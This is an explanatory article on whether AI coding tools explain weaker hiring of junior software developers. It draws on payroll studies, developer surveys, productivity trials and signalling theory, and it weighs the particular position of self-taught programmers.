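# AI coding tools, entry-level software hiring and the value of self-taught experience

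## What can an employer learn from a degree, a job history or self-taught work?

Software developers in the United States earned $154,076 on average in 2024, more than twice the average for all workers, according to Data USA's *Software developers*, a profile that draws on census data. In most countries a developer needs no licence, and much of the material for learning to program is free, so the occupation has always been open to people who taught themselves.

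Hiring of junior developers has weakened since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while demand for experienced developers has held up. Junior developers are programmers early in their careers, but researchers define the group differently, by age (22 to 25), required experience (up to two or three years) or job title. Over the same period, AI tools went from suggesting the next line of code to working as coding agents, which carry out a programming task over many steps with little human input. Economists disagree about how much of the weakness in junior hiring is due to these tools. The question matters particularly to people who learned to program without a degree, because many of them use a first junior job to turn their skills into experience the next employer will recognise.

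An employer cannot directly observe how well a stranger will program. *Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, starts from this problem and describes hiring as an investment under uncertainty, much like buying a lottery ticket. The company starts paying a new employee before it knows how well they will work, and it may take months to find out.

### From advertisement to offer

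Hiring for a junior post usually starts with an advertisement, followed by a résumé filter, a coding test, one or more interviews and an offer. The advertisement lists the programming languages the team uses, often a degree "or equivalent experience", and an experience requirement (a minimum number of years of relevant work). Some people who could do the job read that list and decide not to apply, so the employer never sees them.

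A recruiter, or software that searches for keywords, first narrows down the applicants using a page or two of job titles, dates, degrees and technologies for each person. Two years of writing Java at a bank might mean designing part of the payments system or changing the wording on buttons, and the résumé line can look the same in both cases.

The coding test is often the first time the employer sees the applicant program. Applicants typically solve small, self-contained problems under a time limit, and software checks the answers. A good result is decent evidence that someone can write a short, correct program, but it doesn't show whether they can find a fault in half a million lines of other people's code or work out what a customer's vague request means. If they took the test at home, it also doesn't show whether they, someone else or an AI tool wrote the answers.

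An interviewer can learn more by asking the applicant to defend a decision or by changing the problem halfway through. But nerves distort interviews, and an hour of conversation gives little idea of how somebody works months into a dull project. When the employer makes an offer, it may have watched the applicant think for four or five hours in total, and it still does not know how fast they will learn or how long they will stay.

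Employers do the quickest checks first. Suppose 300 people apply for one post. A recruiter who spends a minute on each résumé needs five hours. A developer who spends half an hour reading each applicant's public code needs 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. So the employer rejects most applicants on the information that is quickest to read and looks closely only at the few who are left.

### Three kinds of evidence

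"Experience" can refer to three different things in conversations about hiring. A *qualification* is a degree, diploma or certificate that an institution awards after assessing the holder. *Paid experience* is time spent in a paid programming job, which is what "years of experience" means in most job advertisements. *Unpaid evidence* is work that shows skill but was not a job, such as personal projects, public code or contributions to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to.

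A degree is quick to check and a third party stands behind it, but it is only a rough measure of ability and may reflect what somebody could do several years ago. A job history also has a third party behind it, the previous employer, who seldom gives a frank account of how the work went. Self-taught work is the only one of the three that lets an employer inspect the work itself, but it takes the longest to read and usually nobody vouches for it. Open-source contributions are a partial exception, because a project's maintainers have to accept a change before it goes in, and the discussion is often public.

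How a person learned to program and what qualifications they hold are separate questions. A self-taught developer here means someone who learned to program mainly outside any course leading to a computing qualification. That person may have a degree in history, which would pass a résumé filter for "a bachelor's degree" but fail one for "a degree in computer science".

### How many developers have no degree, or no computing degree

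Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest regular survey of the occupation. Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) has answers on education from 45,655 professional developers worldwide. About 78% had a bachelor's degree or higher. Around 20% had less: 11.5% had some university study but no degree, 5.4% had stopped at secondary school, 3% held an associate degree (a two-year American qualification) and a few had only primary schooling. For comparison, 35.7% of American adults aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree or higher in 2022, according to the Census Bureau's *Field of Bachelor's Degree in the United States*.

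One developer in five has no bachelor's degree, which is more than official descriptions of the job would suggest. College Board's *Software Developers* reports a US government survey that asked what education software developers need. A bachelor's degree made up 86% of the answers, and only about 10% were anything lower. The two figures come from different samples, so the gap is only indicative. Still, a fair number of developers seem to be underqualified on paper.

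None of these figures covers the subject of the degree, but two annual surveys of web developers ask whether a respondent's degree is related to their work. In State of JS (2025), 23% of the 10,545 people who answered had no degree, 19% had an unrelated degree and 57% had a related one. State of CSS's *Demographics* (2026) found a similar split of 25%, 22% and 54% among 3,589 answers. So about a quarter of these web developers have no degree, while 43% to 46% have no related degree, including those with no degree. The second group is nearly twice the size of the first, so a single figure for "developers without a degree" is unclear unless it specifies which group it counts.

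American census data give only a rough idea of how many software developers have a computing degree. The most common bachelor's subjects among software developers in 2024 were computing (628,261 people), engineering (484,509) and business (155,971), according to Data USA. The census records the field only for bachelor's degrees, so a developer with a bachelor's in music and a master's in computer science appears under music, and a developer without a bachelor's has no field. Engineering also includes computer engineering, so not all of those 484,509 people lack a computing degree. Dice's *Which Degrees Do Software Developers Earn?* (2020), a jobs site's reading of an earlier Stack Overflow survey, overcounts computing degrees. Its figure of 72% combines computer science and software engineering with every other branch of engineering, so it groups a civil engineer who taught themselves to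 code with the computer science graduates.

How people learned to code is a separate measurement. In the 2024 Stack Overflow survey, 82% of respondents had used online resources to learn to code and 49% had learned at school, but respondents could choose several answers, and many clearly did. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked in its 2022 survey which single thing had let respondents take their first big step towards becoming a developer. Formal education got 51%, and the other 49% was split between online courses, books, forums, code schools and other sources. A first step is not the same as most of the learning, so half is probably best treated as a rough upper limit on the self-taught share.

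In the Stack Overflow data, 62% of 18- to 24-year-olds had learned to code at school, compared with 37% of those aged 45 to 54. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Distribution of workers in computer-related occupations by highest level of educational attainment* reports that 34% of Americans in computer-related occupations had no bachelor's degree in 2001. That category is broader than software development and covers one country, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 20% of 2024. Still, both comparisons hint that entering the field without formal study has become less common over a generation.

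These surveys don't reach all developers equally. Stack Overflow recruits mostly through its own website, newsletter and social media accounts, and according to its notes on method, *How do you feel about the length of the survey this year?* (2025), heavy users of the site were more likely to notice the invitation. The sample has also shrunk, from about 65,000 responses in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025 and 30,903 in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The share of respondents who were freelance or self-employed rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026. Some of that increase may be real, and some may come from a change in who responds. Juniors are scarce in the web surveys, and only about 18% of State of CSS respondents who gave an age were in their twenties.

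More seriously, the 20% figure leaves out people who never got a programming job. A self-taught programmer who applied for two hundred jobs and now works in a warehouse is counted as a warehouse worker in the census, and has little reason to fill in a survey for professional developers. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that someone without a degree who is applying now will be hired.

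### Why a degree pays

One reason an employer might value a degree is that it teaches useful skills. The economist Gary Becker developed this idea in *Human Capital* (1964), which treats education as an investment that makes a worker more productive, much as a better machine would. On this account, a computer science graduate earns more because learning subjects such as data structures and operating systems made them able to do more.

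Spence argued that a degree could raise a worker's pay even if it taught nothing. Suppose employers cannot tell which applicants are able, but believe that degree holders are and pay them more. That belief holds up only if able people choose to get the degree and others do not. This happens when the extra pay outweighs the fees, time and effort of getting the degree for able people but not for everyone else. Able people can get the degree more easily because they pass exams with less work and seldom repeat a year. A degree that works this way is a *signal*, something employers can observe that suggests an ability they cannot observe.

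Spence's example has two groups, one twice as productive as the other. In a version with dollar figures, an able developer produces work worth $200,000 over the first few years in a job, and a less able one produces $100,000. Employers pay $200,000 to anyone with a degree and $100,000 to anyone without, so a degree raises pay by $100,000. The degree costs able developers $75,000 and less able ones $150,000. Able developers therefore gain $25,000 by getting one, while the others would lose $50,000 and don't get one. Employers then find that graduates produce $200,000 of work and everyone else produces $100,000, as they believed, so they keep paying the same way.

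In this model, the difficulty of the degree is largely arbitrary. Spence assumed that a degree always costs the able half as much as it costs the others, so any degree that costs the less able between $100,000 and $200,000 sorts people equally well, and everything above the minimum is waste. The signal can also leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are able and no signal exists, employers pay everyone the average, $150,000. With the signal, the able end up with $125,000 after the cost of the degree and the others with $100,000.

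Both accounts predict that graduates earn more, so the pay gap alone doesn't show which is right. In a later review of this research, Spence described measuring the size of signalling effects, "if any", as a separate branch of work. Both accounts are presumably partly true for most degrees. About a fifth of web developers have a degree in an unrelated subject, and their courses will have taught most of them little programming. If employers favour them over people with the same skills and no degree, signalling explains that more easily than human capital does, although a history degree, for example, might also teach someone to write clearly, which developers need to do.

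Recruiters have a reason to prefer graduates whether a degree raises pay because of what it teaches or because it signals ability. The distinction matters more to applicants. If a degree raises pay because of what it teaches, a self-taught person who learned the same material has lost nothing, provided they can get an employer to test them. If it raises pay as a signal, an able person who skipped university looks, on paper, like everyone who could not have finished. The size of this penalty has to be measured.

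### How far one good signal should move an employer

No real signal sorts people as cleanly as Spence's example. Some weak applicants have good portfolios and some strong ones have none, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount of confidence to take from imperfect evidence of this kind. Take an invented case. Of all the applicants for a post, 30% are able. Among the able, 60% have a good portfolio of projects, and among the rest 20% do. The chance that an applicant with a good portfolio is able is then

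$$P(\text{able}\mid\text{good portfolio}) = \frac{0.6\times 0.3}{0.6\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.32}\approx 0.56$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants, 30 are able, and 18 of those have good portfolios. Of the 70 who are not able, 14 also have good portfolios. An employer who keeps only the 32 applicants with good portfolios raises the share who are able from 30% to 56%, but also rejects 12 able people, about 18% of the 68 turned away.

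How much an employer learns from a good portfolio depends mostly on the ratio between the 60% of able applicants who have one and the 20% of other applicants who do. If every applicant had one, the employer would learn nothing from it, so AI tools that can write code for anybody threaten this kind of evidence. The result also depends on the share of applicants who are able. If an easy online application form attracts so many people that only 10% of applicants are able, a good portfolio raises the chance that an applicant is able to just 25%.

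An employer can also combine evidence. Suppose it now gives its 32 candidates a coding test that the able ones pass three times as often as the rest. About 79% of those who pass are able. This assumes that errors in the portfolio and the test are independent, which is optimistic, because a weak applicant who got a friend's help with the portfolio may get the same friend's help with the test.

### Why a beginner cannot supply paid experience

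Paid experience is both training, in Becker's sense, and a signal to employers. A developer on a team learns how to read unfamiliar code, how to release a change without breaking what customers are using, and when to ask for help. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. Someone who has held a programming job for two years has also passed another company's screening, and that company kept employing them after watching them work every day. A new employer benefits from that observation without having done it. It cannot easily tell how much of the value comes from training and how much from selection, but it has little need to.

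Spence separated signals, which applicants can change, from what he called indices, such as age or sex, which they cannot. Paid experience falls between the two. A beginner can choose to enrol on a degree or build an application, but can gain paid experience only if an employer agrees to hire them.

Employers have a reason to withhold that consent. Becker pointed out that workers take general skills, those useful at many companies, with them when they leave, so a company that pays to teach them may be training a competitor's next hire. His solution was for trainees to bear the cost by accepting lower wages while they learned. Lower wages only partly solve the problem in a job where a beginner also takes up the time of well-paid senior colleagues.

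People new to professional programming may already have years of coding experience. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 14.5% of respondents had been coding for less than five years, but 33% had been coding professionally for less than five years. Much of the difference comes from coding at university, at school or at home, which employers ignore if they strictly require professional experience.

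## How far has hiring of junior developers fallen?

Job advertisements are a poor guide to how many beginners companies hire, because a company can advertise a junior post and then fill it with someone senior, or never fill it. Payroll records are better because they include only people a company has started paying.

The most detailed study of payroll records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), by three economists at Stanford University. It tracks employment in the United States up to June 2026 using data from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. The economists have released several versions since August 2025 with different headline numbers, so readers may see 13%, 16% and 19% given for what looks like the same effect.

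### Who is in the payroll data

ADP handles payroll for companies that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a sample of 3.5 to 5 million of them each month from January 2021. They kept only companies with records for every month, because otherwise a company that switched to another payroll provider would look like one that had dismissed all its staff. They counted full-time employees under 70 and split them into six age groups, using the youngest, 22 to 25, to represent people starting a career.

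They then ranked occupations by *AI exposure*, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is used for, not of jobs lost. Their main ranking uses ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on GPT-4's assessments of each occupation's tasks. The economists divided this ranking into five groups, or quintiles. The most exposed quintile includes software developers, accountants, receptionists and customer service staff, and the least exposed includes cleaners, labourers and car mechanics. The quintiles differ greatly in size. On the public dashboard that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, the most exposed quintile held 38% of the sample's jobs in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6%.

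ADP has a job title for only about 70% of the workers. Where a title was missing, the economists used one from another month in the same worker's record if they could. In the most exposed quintile, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in June 2026 was 88% of its November 2022 level with the filled-in titles and 92% without them.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles. In the other three it grew by about 10%. So for every 100 young people in exposed occupations at the start there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is

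$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 0.19$$

The 19% in the headlines is the gap between actual employment and a hypothetical level, and about half of that gap comes from growth in jobs such as nursing, cooking and truck driving. The number of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by 11%.

Older workers have no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations, roughly in line with the other occupations. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The exposed occupations held 57% of this age group's jobs at the start, but growth in other occupations made up for most of the losses.

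The gap is still widening. By the same calculation, it was 15% in July 2025. The 13% and 16% in earlier versions came from a regression that adjusted for whatever was happening at each company, so they can't be compared directly with the 19%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, used the dashboard to report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations shrank by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that. In the most exposed quintile, the fall was about 21% in the West, 13% in the Northeast, 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South.

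None of these figures is specific to programming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed every computer occupation from the data, young workers in the most exposed quintile still trailed those in the least exposed by 19.0 percentage points, compared with 19.3 when computer occupations were included. The 19% figure therefore doesn't measure the fall in junior developer jobs.

### Software developers by age

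An earlier version of the study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. This is a fall in actual headcount, and it is nearly twice the 11% for exposed occupations as a whole.

That number is only precise enough to support "roughly a fifth". It predates the economists' changes to how they match job titles to occupations, and it measures from a peak, which makes any fall look as large as possible. Newer data also show a decline among young developers. The 2026 revision charts developer employment by age up to June 2026, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update describes "large declines" for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

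The fall in developer employment extends past age 25 but shrinks with age, and employment in the oldest groups has grown. This fits the broad pattern of weak demand for juniors and steady demand for experienced people, but only if age is a fair proxy for experience, which it often isn't. A woman who taught herself to program and got her first developer job at 36 counts among the 35- to 40-year-olds, where employment is growing. A 25-year-old with four years of paid work counts as early-career. These series don't show how older beginners are doing, and a beginner without a computing degree may well be older than a new graduate.

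### The total number of developers

The total number of developers has probably changed much less than the number of juniors, since the older age groups have grown. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the dashboard's sample. If developers had the same age mix, a 20% fall in that age group would cut the total by about 1.5%, and 1.6% growth among everyone else would make up for it.

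Employment in the most exposed quintile, with all ages and occupations combined, grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the full sample. A student who looked only at totals like these would conclude that little had happened.

Government surveys include too few young developers to track their employment month by month. The Current Population Survey, which produces the American unemployment rate, covers about 60,000 households, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in it each month. In a sample of 30, three people changing occupation moves the estimate by 10%, and monthly swings of 20% or more are common. News stories that use this survey to report a monthly jump or slump in young developers' employment are mostly reporting noise. The payroll sample, by contrast, has between 250,000 and 350,000 people aged 22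 to 25 across all occupations.

The latest national totals are also hard to interpret. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%. These figures cover the whole economy. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that the effects of AI may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Someone who wanted to be a developer but works in a café counts as employed, so developer hiring can fall without raising the unemployment rate.

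### Fewer hires, not more departures

A company can shrink its junior staff by dismissing people or by not replacing those who leave. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a company where they had not been the month before, and a departure whenever a worker disappeared from a company. They added up hires and departures separately over twelve months and divided each total by the headcount a year earlier.

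Since 2022, hiring and departure rates have both fallen at every age and every level of exposure, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" market. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, departures slowed in the most exposed occupations by no less than they did in the least exposed ones. If companies had been laying off their young staff, departures in exposed occupations would have risen. The gap opened up in hiring, so the losses have mainly affected people trying to get a job rather than those who already had one.

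Headcount falls more slowly than hiring, so a fall of a fifth in the number of young developers probably means a larger fall in the number hired. Suppose companies employ 100 developers aged 22 to 25, with equal numbers at each age, and that they hire everyone at 22 and nobody leaves. Every year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the age group, so companies need 25 new hires to stay level. If they hire only 18 a year, a 28% cut, the group shrinks to 79 after three years, a 21% fall. In practice some people join at 24 or change employers, so the 28% is an illustration and not an estimate.

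Other researchers have mostly found the same thing using different methods. Fortune (2025) described a Harvard study in which hiring for junior and senior roles rose together from 2015 to mid-2022, after which entry-level employment stalled and then declined. A partial exception is a 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. It found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, so in some places the decline may involve layoffs as well as slower hiring.

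Pay has hardly changed. The economists found little difference in base salary trends by age or exposure to AI, and starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. Pay might be expected to fall if employers simply wanted fewer juniors, and some adjustment could be happening in bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's pay but aren't counted in base salary.

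Developers are a slight and unexpected exception to the pattern. After ChatGPT came out, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. This need not mean that employers value juniors more. If the junior jobs that companies stopped filling were mainly the lowest-paid ones, average junior pay would rise without anyone getting a raise. Healthy starting salaries are therefore not a reliable sign that there are plenty of jobs for beginners.

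### How far a national survey agrees

The companies in the study are ADP customers, not a random sample of American employers. They are larger than average, very few have under ten staff, and manufacturers and wholesalers are overrepresented. Their total employment grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while national payroll employment grew by 3.1%. They grew faster partly because the study includes only companies that lasted the whole period. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab and may review the paper to protect confidential information.

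Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey by the Census Bureau. For 22- to 25-year-olds, they compared employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth. In the payroll sample, growth in the most exposed group was 13.2 percentage points lower. In the survey it was 2.2 points lower, with a margin of error from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, which is consistent with no gap but not with one of 13 points.

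Part of the difference may come from the survey. The Census Bureau scales up respondents' answers to match its population estimates, which changed substantially for 2024 because of a new method for counting migration. The bureau now advises against comparing totals across years, as this calculation does. Counting the respondents without scaling raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points, about a third of the payroll figure.

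The rest depends heavily on the industry. The table shows the same gap by sector, in percentage points, with the survey restricted to full-time employees to match the payroll sample. A negative number means young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind.

| Sector | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 |
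| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |

The two sources give nearly the same results for professional services, information and finance, the sector that includes software companies, consultancies and banks. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government offices. It is reasonable to doubt that employment of young workers in exposed occupations across the American economy is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The evidence is stronger that young people have lost ground in the kinds of company that employ many developers, because a household survey unconnected to ADP found this too.

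That agreement has limits, because the survey's margin of error for this one sector runs from 7 to 35 points and the sector also contains accountants, paralegals and loan officers. The comparison also ends in 2024, and the equivalent payroll gap had grown to about 20 points by mid-2026. Summarising the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that there are "legitimate questions" about how well the payroll results generalise. They also point to government administrative records, which show the same broad pattern when sorted by age and industry in a Census Bureau working paper.

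Another concern is that the sample is biased towards large, established companies. If young developers had moved to small new companies, the payroll data would show job losses even though they had only changed employers.

### New graduates at large technology companies and startups

Some evidence about startups comes from an interested party, the venture capital firm SignalFire. It manages about $3 billion, invests in AI companies and uses its recruitment data to help the companies it backs. Its report on technology hiring, SignalFire (2025), draws on a database of more than 650 million people and compares the 15 largest technology companies by market value with startups that had recently raised money from the 100 leading venture funds.

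In 2024, new graduates made up 7% of hires at the large companies and under 6% at the startups. The large companies hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and more than 50% fewer than in 2019. The startups hired 11% fewer than in 2023 and more than 30% fewer than in 2019. Hiring of mid-level and senior staff recovered in 2024 after a poor 2023, but hiring of new graduates did not.

So juniors do not seem to have moved to startups, at least not to the well-funded ones that SignalFire follows. SignalFire's data would miss a five-person web agency, and ADP's data mostly would too.

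If the large companies hired 25% fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023, and about 50% fewer than in 2019, their hiring was already down about a third by 2023. By the same calculation, startups' hiring was down roughly a fifth. About two-thirds of the large companies' decline had therefore happened by the end of 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, when AI tools could do far less programming than they can now. SignalFire thought the end of low interest rates was probably a bigger cause than AI.

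Graduates of the best-known courses were hit as well. SignalFire found that the share of graduates from the top 20 American engineering programmes who got jobs at seven of the largest technology companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon, had more than halved since 2022. Someone without a degree is unlikely to find it easier to get hired there. These companies are the most selective in the industry, though, and when they hire less, their usual recruits can end up in jobs at less famous companies that would otherwise have gone to other beginners.

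These figures cover all new-graduate hires, including those in sales, marketing and design, not just developers. They seem to rest largely on public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often leave incomplete. They also leave out anybody without a degree, so they don't show whether self-taught programmers are finding first jobs. SignalFire invests in AI and advises companies on hiring, so it benefits when people believe that AI is transforming recruitment. Its decision to put more weight on interest rates than on AI is therefore somewhat reassuring.

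### Britain and Denmark

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the United States. Klein Teeselink (2025) also found a decline in entry-level employment in occupations exposed to AI in the United Kingdom, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found minimal effects on the earnings or hours of entry-level workers in Denmark.

The Danish result does not necessarily contradict the American one. Earnings and hours describe people who have jobs, while the change in the American data is in hiring, and pay has barely moved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed other possible reasons for the difference, including labour market institutions, statistical methods and how each study measured the use of AI. Neither study is specifically about software developers, so neither can confirm or rule out a fall of a fifth among young developers outside the United States.

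## Why would a tool that helps beginners reduce demand for them?

In the largest trial of an AI coding assistant, less experienced developers gained the most from it. Although this should make juniors better value, American companies have cut their hiring of young developers and kept or added older ones. These findings are compatible because the trial measured how much more people get done with the tool, while companies base hiring on how much work they have and who can do it most cheaply.

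### Who gains from AI coding tools

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests the next few lines of code as a developer types. Among the 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt it and gained more from it.

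The random choice makes this good evidence that the tool caused the gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. A "task" here means something like a proposed change to shared code, and counting tasks doesn't show how valuable each one was. A junior who proposes more changes also gives senior colleagues more to review.

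*Management Science* published the paper in 2026, but the tools in the experiments are several generations old. Microsoft's experiment began in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Accenture's began in July 2023.

Experienced developers fared worse in a later trial. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that between February and June 2025 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The programmer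 Simon Willison pointed out that the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

METR attributed the slowdown partly to the size and complexity of the projects, and partly to unwritten knowledge that the developers had and the AI lacked. A tool that suggests where to look saves a newcomer more time than a developer with five years on the project, who already knows. That would fit with the Copilot result, but METR's trial had no juniors in it, so it can't show that juniors gain more than seniors.

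METR started a new trial in August 2025, with more developers and the latest tools, and published the results in February 2026. Returning participants took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both margins of error include the possibility of a slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so it likely understates the gain.

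TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed those data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI, so developers seem to have some idea of where the tools help. The estimate for the developer who gained the most was 25%, though the largest of several dozen estimates is bound to be partly due to luck.

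These trials cover tools from late 2022 to about the end of 2025. The best evidence that juniors gain most comes from the oldest tool, which completes lines of code. It is less clear whether juniors also gain most from coding agents that take on whole tasks, because the user has to judge a finished piece of work.

### When a faster junior means fewer juniors

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new tool takes over some of them, speeds up others and doesn't change the rest. Whether a company needs more or fewer people depends on which tasks the tool affects and how much the total work grows.

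Suppose a company has 400 hours of routine coding a week, such as fixing small bugs, writing tests and adding fields to forms. That is enough work for ten juniors at 40 hours each. If an AI tool cuts the work to 300 hours, the company needs 7.5 juniors, a quarter fewer. A trial would look like a success because each junior gets a third more done per hour, but the company would need a third more routine coding to keep all ten.

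If a tool cuts the time for each piece of work by a share $s$, the amount of work has to grow by

$$g=\frac{s}{1-s}$$

to keep the same number of people busy. A 25% cut needs 33% more work. A 50% cut needs twice as much work, and an 80% cut needs five times as much. So the growth that a company needs rises much faster than the time it saves, and a company that kept all its juniors after adopting autocomplete might not keep them after adopting agents. The gain in the Copilot trial is at the mild end: 26% more tasks in the same time means about 21% less time per task, and the invented company would need eight juniors.

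The company can go from ten juniors to eight by not replacing two who leave or are promoted. This is consistent with the fall in hiring in American payroll records.

This example assumes that juniors keep doing the routine coding. But the tool speeds up senior developers too, and that can change who does the work. Suppose a junior costs the company $40 an hour and a senior costs $100. A task takes the junior five hours, plus an hour of the senior's time to explain it and check the result, so it costs $300. The senior could do it alone in three and a half hours for $350, so the company gives it to the junior.

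Now both get an AI tool. The junior's time falls by 60%, to two hours, and the senior's falls by 50%, to an hour and three-quarters. The junior gains more, as in the Copilot trial. But the senior still spends an hour explaining the task and checking the junior's work, so the task costs $180 if the junior does it and $175 if the senior does it alone.

No one would stop hiring juniors over five dollars, but the gap widens as the tool improves. If it halves both their times again, the junior's version costs $140 and the senior's costs $87.50. The gap grows because the tool hasn't reduced the senior's hour of supervision. The junior would then be cheaper only if supervision took less than about half an hour.

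These numbers are invented, but they show that it matters how much extra work there is when software becomes cheaper and how much senior time a junior takes up. A trial of individual speed doesn't measure either.

### When cheaper software brings more work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is, meaning how much more people buy when the price falls.

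Demand for software is probably elastic where cost was the only obstacle. Many companies have long lists of improvements they never get round to, and many small businesses run on spreadsheets because they can't afford custom software. Elsewhere demand is much less elastic. A hospital needs only one payroll system, so it won't buy a second when prices fall.

Coding is also only part of what software costs. If it makes up a third of a project's cost, and the rest goes on design, customer meetings, testing, sales and keeping the system running, a tool that cuts coding costs by 25% cuts the project's cost by only about 8%. For the invented company to keep its ten juniors, its customers would have to order a third more software in response to a price cut of about 8% at most, and few products see demand rise that much after such a small price cut.

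Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 about their use of Claude. They estimated that nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with it. They also reported using Claude in about 59% of their work and being about 50% more productive with it.

If 59% of the work involves Claude and 27% of that is new, then about 16% of all the work is new. An engineer who used to produce 100 units of work now produces 150, and about 24 of those are new. The other 26 extra units are work somebody would have done anyway, either later or after the company had hired more people. So only about half of the extra output is work that exists because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and METR's trial suggests developers are poor judges of their own speed.

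The new work the engineers mentioned included nice-to-have data dashboards, documentation, extra tests and small fixes to untidy code. Companies used to give beginners tasks like these, but much of this work wasn't worth paying a person to do. Growth in such work improves the software without creating junior jobs.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Another explanation for the gap between juniors and seniors is that they know different kinds of things. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the syntax of a programming language or a standard sorting method. Experienced developers also have tacit knowledge from years of practice. They may know that a certain customer's requests always mean something else, or feel uneasy about a design before they can explain why.

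Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which is the core of formal education, and that it complements the tacit knowledge of senior employees. Language models learn from written text, and people have written a great deal about programming. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, AI may be automating the easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while helping experienced people get more done with the same judgement.

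The economists tested the idea with indices of how much each occupation depends on codified and on tacit knowledge. As the theory predicts, employment of young workers fell in occupations that involve codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that involve tacit knowledge.

The two results don't hold up equally well. When the economists controlled for the level of education in each occupation, the codified result disappeared, but the tacit result for experienced workers remained. Occupations that depend on codified knowledge are largely the ones graduates enter, so it is hard to separate the effect of the knowledge from whatever else has been happening to young graduates. The economists acknowledge that education could be a rival explanation or the way AI has its effect. If AI replaces what people learn on a degree course, controlling for education removes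 part of the effect they were looking for. They can't tell from the data which it is, so the claim that AI rewards tacit knowledge has better support than the claim that it replaces codified knowledge.

Another test compared occupations by how people use AI. Anthropic publishes an index that matches requests to Claude with the tasks of different occupations and classifies them as automation, where Claude does the task, or as complementary use, where a person works with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mainly use Claude for automation. In occupations where people mainly work with it, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The index covers only one company's product, and it sorts requests by task rather than by the user's job, so a hobbyist's request for help with a program probably counts towards software development.

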